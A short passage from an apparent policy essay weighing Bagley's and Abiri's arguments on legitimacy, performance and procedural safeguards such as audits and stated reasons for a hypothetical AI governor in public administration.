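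The Dutch childcare cases support part of his argument, since the appeals ended up giving the harsh policy more authority. Abiri disagrees about performance, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if people did not recognize its right to decide. Both make claims about what the public will accept, which may differ by country or service.

Bagley's argument is strongest against requirements that add steps without giving anyone new information or a realistic chance of changing the result, such as a 90-page justification that no tribunal member can check. It is weaker against audits, clear reasons and cases that people decide by hand, because these help the public find out how well the government is performing. They would be particularly valuable under an AI governor, because the public might otherwise know about its performance only from its own reports.
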